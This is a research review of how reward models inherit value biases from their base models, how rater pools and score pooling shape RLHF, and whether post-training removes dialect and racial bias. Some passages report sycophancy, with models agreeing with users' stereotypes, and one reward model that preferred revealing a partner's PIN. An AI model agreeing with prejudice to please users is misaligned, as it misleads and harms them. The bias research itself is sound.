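*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how the original language model influences the reward model built from it. It follows up on *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), by largely the same team, which had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built from Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

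The 2026 study tested ten leading reward models, four built from Gemma and six from Llama, with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The study used a dictionary compiled by psychologists, which lists words about agency, such as "success" and "ability", and communion, such as "family" and "friendship". For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

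The difference was moderate and relative, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

These categories are connected to gender bias because the dictionary builds on research showing that recommendation letters describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. Christian and colleagues showed that values carry over from one model to another, but they did not test whether the reward models treat descriptions of men and women differently, so their results do not show that gender stereotypes also carry over.

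### Tracing the leanings to the base models

Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. Llama again leaned towards agency and Gemma towards communion, both in the base models and after instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests).

The researchers also used the RLHF solution in reverse. For any two language models, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second, and it is proportional to log [P₂(y) / P₁(y)]. They calculated this for every token, giving more weight to tokens that at least one of the models was likely to use. The reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom", lowest for a formatting mark, and second lowest for "Love". They repeated the calculation for 21 pairs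 of Gemma and Llama models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair. The gap generally grew with model size.

To find out whether preference data could remove the difference between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, researchers trained their own from each with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, but largely overcoming it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. The choice of dataset made little difference.

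Even that amount was not always enough. A reward model built from Qwen, a Chinese model, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and it still differed from the other two after 106,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues also examined two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a striking gap between the Llama and Gemma versions. The training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the model's values.

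These experiments are strong evidence that the choice of starting model matters, since nothing else differed. They can't show which model is closer to what raters want, or what in the pretraining caused the difference. Comparisons about love and freedom are probably rare in general preference data, so a smaller set about those subjects might work better than 100,000 general ones.

### A less stable leaning on dialect

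Research on dialect suggests that reward models do not always inherit the leanings of the models they are built from. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gave ten reward models the same problems in Standard American English and in AAL, each with the same correct answer, and compared the scores. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but not consistently in one direction. Averaged over the models, scores were higher with Standard English for algorithm problems and with AAL for logic and planning problems. All the differences were small. In one family of reward models, the version built from a base Llama model favoured Standard English by 0.41 points, while the version built after instruction tuning favoured AAL by 0.19. Post-training before the reward model is built can therefore reverse a leaning as well as pass it on.

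Elle also scored single words using Christian and colleagues' method. Words that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than words that appeared only in the Standard English texts, such as "regardless", even though full problems in AAL sometimes scored lower. A reward model's preferences for single words may therefore not reliably predict how it scores whole answers. However, the earlier token study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which makes the results about agency and communion somewhat more convincing.

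It is also unclear whether the dialect gaps would affect a language model. Elle changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, but RLHF depends only on differences in score between answers to the same question. If a reward model takes half a point off every answer to a question in AAL, the same answer still scores highest, and the solution for P(y) does not change. Scoring several different answers to each version of a question would show whether the dialect changes which answer the reward model scores highest.

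## Who gives the feedback and how reliable it is

Human feedback makes a model favour the answers its raters prefer, so the result depends on who the raters are and how carefully they choose. Companies publish little about either. Researchers who recorded the backgrounds of their own raters found that people often disagree because they want different things, not only because they make mistakes. Standard training combines all the raters' choices into one score per answer, which can leave a minority with almost no influence.

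### Who the raters are

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's widely used HH dataset, which doesn't show who made which choice. Commercial projects now involve far more people. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors and that several lost their jobs for having AI do the work. If nobody notices this, the "human" feedback contains another model's preferences and biases. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that some contractors also read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models.

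*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI. After an AI interviewer questioned her about her CV, Mercor, a company that sells training data, hired her on condition that she passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for chatbots, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose model she was training. On her next project she judged chatbot conversations by set criteria, such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

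A rater who applies a client's checklist reports how well an answer meets the client's standard, which may differ from her own preference. Hiring a more varied workforce may therefore change the ratings little if all raters have to apply the same checklist.

Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who do such work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, covers problems such as time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training.

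### Different people prefer different answers

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including one by Santurkar and colleagues, to support the view that human preferences are not universal and that fitting a model to one set of them can do harm. The most detailed evidence about individual raters comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Participants rated answers from up to four models at a time on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no rules about what makes an answer good.

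The ranking of the 21 models, all from 2023 or earlier, depended on who was rating. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa. Rankings based on only 100 people were noisy, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from their US sample, found the model that group rated highest, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Compared with representative groups, all-white groups chose models that suited the whole sample at least as well but suited non-white people less well. An average over the population can therefore hide worse results for a minority. No model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one was people's first choice only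 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

Models also tend to write similar answers, which limits raters' choices. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose between answers that expressed different values. For example, a chatbot might offer religious comfort or secular advice to someone struggling with a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country, but when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The models' positions matched only 41% of people's preferences.

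On average, a set of four answers from one model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers then had GPT-4o pick the answers that best expressed a particular value, such as tradition, and trained models on its choices. Training on choices from the ordinary sets barely changed the models, but models trained on choices from the more varied sets expressed the chosen value better than the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from such data, but not what any group of people wants.

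Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build a dataset, Community Alignment, and paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education. The table compares Community Alignment with the two older datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English | Shows who made each choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | Yes |
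| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | Yes |

PRISM and Community Alignment both have gaps in whom they represent. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that more than 65% of PRISM's participants are white and over 40% are from the United States or the United Kingdom. Community Alignment covers only five countries. *CARE* (2025) fills a different gap by providing people's ratings of answers to questions about particular cultures in several languages.

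Agarwal and colleagues tried to cover more countries without recruiting raters. They took survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models turn them into about 500,000 imaginary dilemmas. Each dilemma came with one answer the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. Training a separate model for each of five countries reduced the error on a different measure of national culture by up to 27.7%. In blind tests, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values.

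However, the survey respondents never saw these answers, so the dataset relies on language models to predict what people would choose. The researchers checked examples by hand for generic stereotypes. The blind tests are a weaker safeguard because repeating a stereotype can make an answer seem typical of a country.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of quality for feedback is how often raters agree. Two raters who guess will also agree sometimes, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

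κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. With two equally likely choices, chance gives 50%. If the raters agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If two raters each mark 5% of answers as stereotyped, they would agree on 90.5% of answers by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²), and in nearly all of those both would mark no stereotype. If they actually agree on 92%, κ is only 0.16.

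A low kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer in each pair, but each rater picks the wrong one by accident 20% of the time. Two raters will agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), and kappa is 0.36. If instead nobody makes mistakes but 20% of people prefer the other answer, two random raters will also agree in 68% of cases. More rater training would help in the first case, but in the second it could only teach the minority to hide its view. Showing raters the same pair again would tell the two cases apart, because careless raters would often contradict themselves and people with a settled preference would not.

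Yeh and colleagues examined a sample of Anthropic's HH data to find out why people disagreed. They attributed 37% of the low-agreement comparisons to different thresholds (people noticed the same fault but disagreed about how serious it was), 29% to different criteria, and 28% to subjective questions, such as requests for travel tips with no information about the traveller. Clear mistakes can account for very few of these cases.

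In other comparisons, both answers were bad. Raters had no way to report this, so they had to choose arbitrarily or on some minor detail.

### What a reward model absorbs

Even when raters' choices are reliable, a reward model may not learn them. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a small open reward model before and after training on the HH data. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence, then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to an answer's score, which they call the feature imprint. Before training, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points; afterward, it raised the score by 2.09. Eloquence, which the dataset's creators had not set out to reward, still added 0.81 points after training, down from 1.40.

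A second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model, even after training on this dataset, gives the higher score to the answer that the rater rejected. It was 26%. The table shows how the model's agreement with raters changed and how often GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported the rater's choice.

| Reward model's preference | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with rater |
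|---|---|---|
| Matched the rater before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

Where the reward model never matched the rater's choice, GPT-4 Turbo usually didn't match it either. Revel and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous or noisy choices in the data. The two models may also share a preference that the raters don't have. A developer could use the same regression to test whether a reward model gives lower scores to responses that contain stereotypes.

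### Cleaning the data

Developers can try to find unreliable choices automatically, then remove or reverse them. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets by training Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned version. One of the best methods flagged a choice as unreliable when more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained models' answers.

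| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove flagged choices | Reverse flagged choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing choices worked better than reversing them on all four datasets. A likely reason is that when the committee is wrong, removal loses one good example but reversal adds a bad one. Yeh and Li also found that several judges worked better than one.

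These scores measure general quality, not social bias. A committee vote doesn't show whether an unusual choice was careless or sincere, so cleaning may remove the preferences of people who differ from the majority. The cleaned dataset would then look more consistent and produce higher scores while representing fewer people.

### A proposal without data

Raters' circumstances may also affect their choices. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters who work under stress or have been reviewing disturbing material may start to prefer different answers, such as more emotionally validating ones. They have no data for this hypothesis yet, but they set out five predictions, a way to audit models and a plan for a pilot study.

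If the effects of strain varied randomly from rater to rater, they would mostly cancel out in a large dataset. But raters on the same project often share deadlines and material, so their preferences could all shift in the same direction. If rested raters chose the more validating answer 50% of the time, strained raters chose it 70% of the time, and each group supplied half the data, that answer would win 60% of comparisons. Agreement statistics would not reveal the problem, because strained raters would agree with one another. To test this, researchers would need records of raters' working hours and previous tasks, which companies rarely publish.

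### What pooling does to a minority

A 60% majority among raters can change a model a great deal, whatever the reason for the majority. Under the reward formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, RLHF multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by exp(0.405 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With λ at 1, the model gives the minority's answer 40% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With λ at 0.5, this falls to 31%. With λ at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 in favor of the majority's answer, and the minority's answer appears about 1.7% of the time.

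The formula also leaves out how much each answer matters to people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants, while each poorer student gains 10. Mentioning the grants then gives an average benefit of 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But users prefer the answer without them in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score answers that mention them lower.

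Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data, such as a student's income or a rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

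The Borda count can overrule a majority. If 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins even though most raters prefer A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A reward model can score answer B above answer A even though most raters prefer A, because raters always prefer B to a third answer, C. Without C in the data, A would score higher. The choice of answers to show raters can therefore change which one ranks first, even when nobody would choose the extra answer.

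Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this rule gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would rank first with 60%.

### Alternatives to a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters disagree about the answer. They tested this on the HH data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. In one version of the method, the answers themselves, as opposed to hidden context, accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the model had detected the raters' different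 standards.

A developer can then be cautious and choose answers by the low end of their range of scores. The researchers tested this on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for another version of the new method that used the low end of the range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% instead of 68.2%. The method can show that raters disagree, but it can't determine whose preference should prevail.

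Another option is to train a separate reward model or language model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this with PRISM data from seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. *PALMs* (2026) trains one language model for each of the five countries in Community Alignment. The training sets range from 92,348 comparisons for France to 192,696 for India. Separate models keep a large country's preferences from outweighing a small one's, but they still pool everyone within each country. The preferences of a religious minority in India could be outweighed in an Indian model just as they would be in a global one. The developer also has to know, or guess, which group a user belongs to.

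Jury learning keeps the perspectives of dissenting raters instead of reducing all ratings to a single majority label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe it in their review of earlier work, along with a study in which models that preserved individual raters' perspectives could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. Someone still has to choose whose perspectives to include and how much weight to give each. Others can criticize that choice, whereas in ordinary pooling the mix of perspectives depends on who happened to be hired.

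### Reward models and African American Language

Speakers of African American Language (AAL) are one group whose preferences a pooled reward model may learn poorly. *Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers used software to translate the prompts and answers into AAL and checked whether the models still scored the preferred answer higher. All 17 were less accurate in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When a prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in AAL it scored an answer that revealed the PIN higher. Unlike the dialect gaps that Elle measured, this gap changes which answer scores higher, so it could affect RLHF directly.

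The evidence that reward models score AAL itself lower is mixed. All 17 models gave lower scores to the translated AAL answers than to the mainstream originals. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no clear preference. The translation software may produce unnatural sentences that would score badly in any dialect. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because most were tweets with no prompt and reward models are built to score answers to prompts.

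When the prompt was in AAL, every model scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply translated into AAL. RLHF with these reward models would therefore tend to train a chatbot to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Some users may prefer that. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because it could give AAL speakers worse answers in either dialect.

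The same weakness could affect data cleaning. A committee of reward models that is less accurate in AAL would wrongly flag more of the choices about AAL text, which is already scarce in preference data. Yeh and Li did not report results by dialect, so how often this happens is unknown.

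## What human feedback changes and what it leaves in place

Researchers study how human feedback affects bias by testing the same model before and after feedback training. Their results disagree, partly because they test different things. Feedback often makes a model more careful when a question explicitly names a group. It usually has less effect on what the model associates with a dialect, or on which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability.

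### Better answers to open questions

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT produced somewhat less toxic text than GPT-3 but did no better on tests of bias, including CrowS-Pairs. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues cite later work in which models trained with RLHF, especially larger ones, expressed stronger political views and more racial bias.

Current chatbots do very well on tests that name groups. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, which means the finished model nearly always answers "unknown" when it should. Working out how much of this is due to feedback would require a score for the same model before post-training. That earlier score can be hard to get. Yahia and colleagues found that snapshots from pretraining often failed to give a valid answer to BBQ questions, even after seeing five examples.

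### Agreeing with stereotypes

Li and colleagues compared four models at each stage of training: three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B. They used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained one copy of the result with PPO and another with DPO.

At each stage, they showed the model 1,152 stereotyped statements and asked whether it agreed. The statements covered 24 groups and 16 topics, with three wordings for each combination of group and topic. The bias score is the share of "yes" answers, rather than "no" or neutral ones. It rose from below 0.4 in the original models to over 0.8 after PPO or DPO, and most of the increase came from the supervised fine-tuning.

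Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Many comparisons in the HH data reward helpfulness, which could teach a model to agree with the user. The researchers did not test this explanation, but another of their experiments is consistent with it. They described 983 immoral acts and asked whether each was against human morality. The share of wrong "no" answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, which they count as an ethical improvement. But because the right answer was always "yes", a model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would also look more ethical on this test, and it would look more prejudiced on the other test.

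If this is what happened, the test measures agreement more than stereotyping. Including the opposite of each statement would help distinguish the two. Suppose a model agrees with 80% of the stereotypes. If it also agrees with 80% of the opposite statements, it tends to agree whatever the statement says, but if it agrees with only 20% of them, it favours the stereotypes. The starting score is also uncertain, because a base model has not learned to answer questions, and a rambling reply that is neither "yes" nor "no" would lower its score. Part of the rise could therefore come from models learning to give a clear answer.

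A chatbot that endorses prejudice because a user has expressed it can still do harm. To fix this, a developer would need to make the model less likely to agree with users in general, as well as change what it has learned about particular groups.

### The same message in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice by playing people recordings in two dialects and asking them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this "matched guise" technique to language models. It works as follows:

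1. The researchers take a text in African American Language (AAL), such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a version in Standard American English, which begins "I am so happy".
2. They put each version into a prompt that asks about the person who said it, without mentioning race.
3. They compare how probable the model considers words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" after each version.

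For each trait, they calculate an association score:

score = average over text pairs of log [P(trait | AAL version) / P(trait | standard version)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after the AAL version and 0.001 after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly with AAL. Because the ratio compares two probabilities of the same word, it doesn't matter that some adjectives are more common than others. The researchers also compared AAL and standard texts with different meanings, which is less rigorous but more realistic, because people who speak different dialects often write about different subjects.

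Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models. They took their adjectives from studies, conducted between 1933 and 2012, of the stereotypes Americans held about ethnic groups. They also asked the models about African Americans by name. The table shows the adjectives that three of the models associated most strongly with each.

| Model | Human feedback? | African Americans, named openly | Speakers of AAL, race not mentioned |
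|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | Yes | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The models' associations with AAL were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in the earlier studies, and were closest to those from 1933. The associations also affected the models' decisions. The models matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAL.

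The researchers checked whether a general bias against non-standard English could explain the results, and concluded that it could not adequately do so. Each of the eight AAL features they tested, such as "finna" for the near future, evoked the stereotypes on its own, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide racism without removing it. The table is good evidence that covert prejudice can survive feedback, but weaker evidence that feedback caused the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, because GPT-2 and GPT-4 also differ in size, training data and much else. RoBERTa and T5 also produced more positive overt stereotypes than any recorded among people, even though they had no human feedback.

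### Training a model and testing it again

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, addressed this problem by training models themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B on the HH data in three ways: with DPO, with a related method that also needs no reward model, and with a form of reinforcement learning that uses one. They then repeated the matched guise test. They also tried another base model (Mistral 7B), two other preference datasets, and three passes through the HH data instead of one.

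Llama 3 initially linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAL, and neutral ones with Standard American English. None of the training methods changed this pattern much. Mistral started with a different pattern and largely kept it. When the texts in the two dialects had different meanings, almost every model linked less prestigious jobs with AAL, both before and after training.

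The table shows how far DPO moved the average association score for personality traits.

| Model and data | Texts with same meaning | Texts with different meanings | Race named openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | +0.175 | −0.026 | −0.365 |
| Llama 3, with supervised fine-tuning first | +0.053 | +0.044 | −0.032 |
| Llama 3, with preference data in AAL | +0.157 | +0.257 | +0.007 |
| Mistral | +0.044 | −0.028 | −0.116 |

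A change of +0.175 means that the typical trait became about 19% more probable after AAL text, relative to standard text. These averages include good and bad traits, so a positive number does not mean that the model became more prejudiced. The changes for openly named groups look larger, but they are less reliable because they are based on the few words that name a race, while the dialect results are based on thousands of texts in each dialect.

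Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the associations harder to change. In case the models needed more exposure to AAL, the researchers also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 HH examples into the dialect, but the overall pattern persisted.

Barnhart and colleagues also tested Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version, which has had far more training than they could do themselves. When the texts had the same meaning, it came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it linked nearly all of them with Standard American English. The researchers interpret this as a new bias replacing an old one. Alternatively, the model may be more likely to follow AAL text with something other than a trait, which would lower every score even if its associations with the speaker were no more negative.

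The study also suggests that feedback does not always make overt stereotypes positive. When the prompt named the race, all the models tested, including the post-trained ones, still linked unfavourable traits with African Americans. The polite answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably depended on their developers' training data, and general preference data did not reproduce them in this study.

These results have two limits. The researchers lacked the resources to retrain the whole model, so they adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and full training might have changed more. They also note that the preference data was not designed to remove covert bias.

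### Comparing speakers and naming identities

Three studies from 2026 extend the work on dialect. They tested finished models, so they can show which biases remain after post-training but not how post-training changed them.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate 2,019 tweets in AAL and their standard translations from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the standard versions score 0.3 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 0.5, *d* is 0.6.

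When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated Standard American English as more articulate, with gaps of about 0.59 to 0.69. Most gaps grew when the models saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, *d* increased by 52% on average. Employers and landlords usually compare applicants with one another, so a test that presents them one at a time may underestimate the bias.

Some of the gap may reflect the tweets' informality more than prejudice. The gap was largest for traits such as "articulate" and "unsophisticated", which could describe a tweet's style, and smallest for "determined", which more clearly describes character.

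Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect widened the gap further when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini compared tweets side by side. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were more positive when race was explicit, but the two studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans without showing any of their writing, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweet and added the name of its dialect. A model may have learned to describe a group favorably in general and still rate a text lower when told that it is in that group's dialect.

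In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) examined how models treat users rather than how models describe them. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to continue 2,219 openings taken from Wikipedia, on subjects such as race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, white or Singaporean. Others stated no identity but had the request written in African American Language (AAL) or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English.

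The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused requests in dialect. Their answers to dialect requests were closer to the original Wikipedia text, but more negative in tone, particularly about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to identity words but not to dialect that implies the same identity. Native speakers did not write the dialect requests, which were also more casual than the others ("Yo, I'ma need some help"), so informality may explain part of the difference.

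Most of this research compares AAL with Standard American English, which makes it hard to tell whether models react to a speaker's race or to the dialect's low prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Models should treat the two Nigerian varieties alike if race or origin matters most, but treat Pidgin worse if prestige does. The researchers wrote 260 sets of equivalent sentences and had ten open models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. They found that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes, so a developer who corrected only the bias against AAL might leave biases against other dialects in place.

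### When "black" could be a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with Meta's post-trained version. They wrote 9,232 prompts in two forms that differed as little as possible. The explicit form asked the model how much it agreed that "black" is related to a revolver and "white" to a wallet. The implicit form asked the model to pair the words itself. Other prompts used words about guilt, innocence, and good or bad qualities.

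| Type of prompt | Unbiased result | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the model's agreement with the stereotype, but the model chose the stereotyped pairing far more often. Sun and colleagues argue that the post-trained model did not treat "black" as a reference to race, so its safety training had no effect. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model chose the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, less often than chance.

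Researchers tested this explanation in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, the copied activity favoured "colour", while in the base model it did not strongly favour either answer. Replacing the activity for the two words with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

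The experiment is good evidence that the model's cautious behaviour depends on recognising race, but the 91.4% figure may not measure racial bias. If the model reads "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with "revolver" because many revolvers are black, or with bad qualities because English often links darkness with evil. The result for names is probably a better guide to how the model would treat people, and it suggests that post-training worked, or even overcorrected. But a dialect doesn't name a race either, so the same failure to recognise race could help explain why covert bias against AAL persists after feedback.

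### Swapping parts of the model before and after post-training

Yahia and colleagues looked for bias inside three small models: OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They gave each model pairs of sentences from StereoSet and measured how much more probable it considered the stereotyped one. They then repeated the measurement after adding random noise to the model's representation of the group, which weakened the preference. Finally, they restored the original internal activity at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned:

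recovery = (restored − disrupted) / (original − disrupted)

For example, if the preference is 0.10 originally, 0.02 with noise and 0.08 after the repair, the repair recovers 0.06 of the 0.08 lost, or 75%. Points with a high recovery help produce the bias.

The same points mattered before and after post-training. The researchers then repaired the post-trained model with activity from its base model, and the base model with activity from the post-trained one. This worked about as well as using each model's own activity, so the two versions' representations of the stereotypes were nearly interchangeable.

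The strength of the preferences also changed little. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three models. Gender stereotypes remained the strongest and racial ones the weakest.

This is the most direct evidence that post-training leaves learned associations in place, but it needs a comparison. Post-training may leave the internal activity for most concepts interchangeable, whether or not they involve bias. Repeating the exchange with a behavior that post-training clearly changes, such as when a model refuses a request, would show whether the method can detect a difference.

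The experiment also measures the probabilities the model assigns to sentences, not its answers to users. Post-training can change a model's writing a great deal. Thaler and colleagues found that OLMo 7B wrote too few female characters before post-training and too many after it.

### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers have used these steps to adapt the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People are typically slower when a pairing goes against a stereotype, such as women with careers and men with family.

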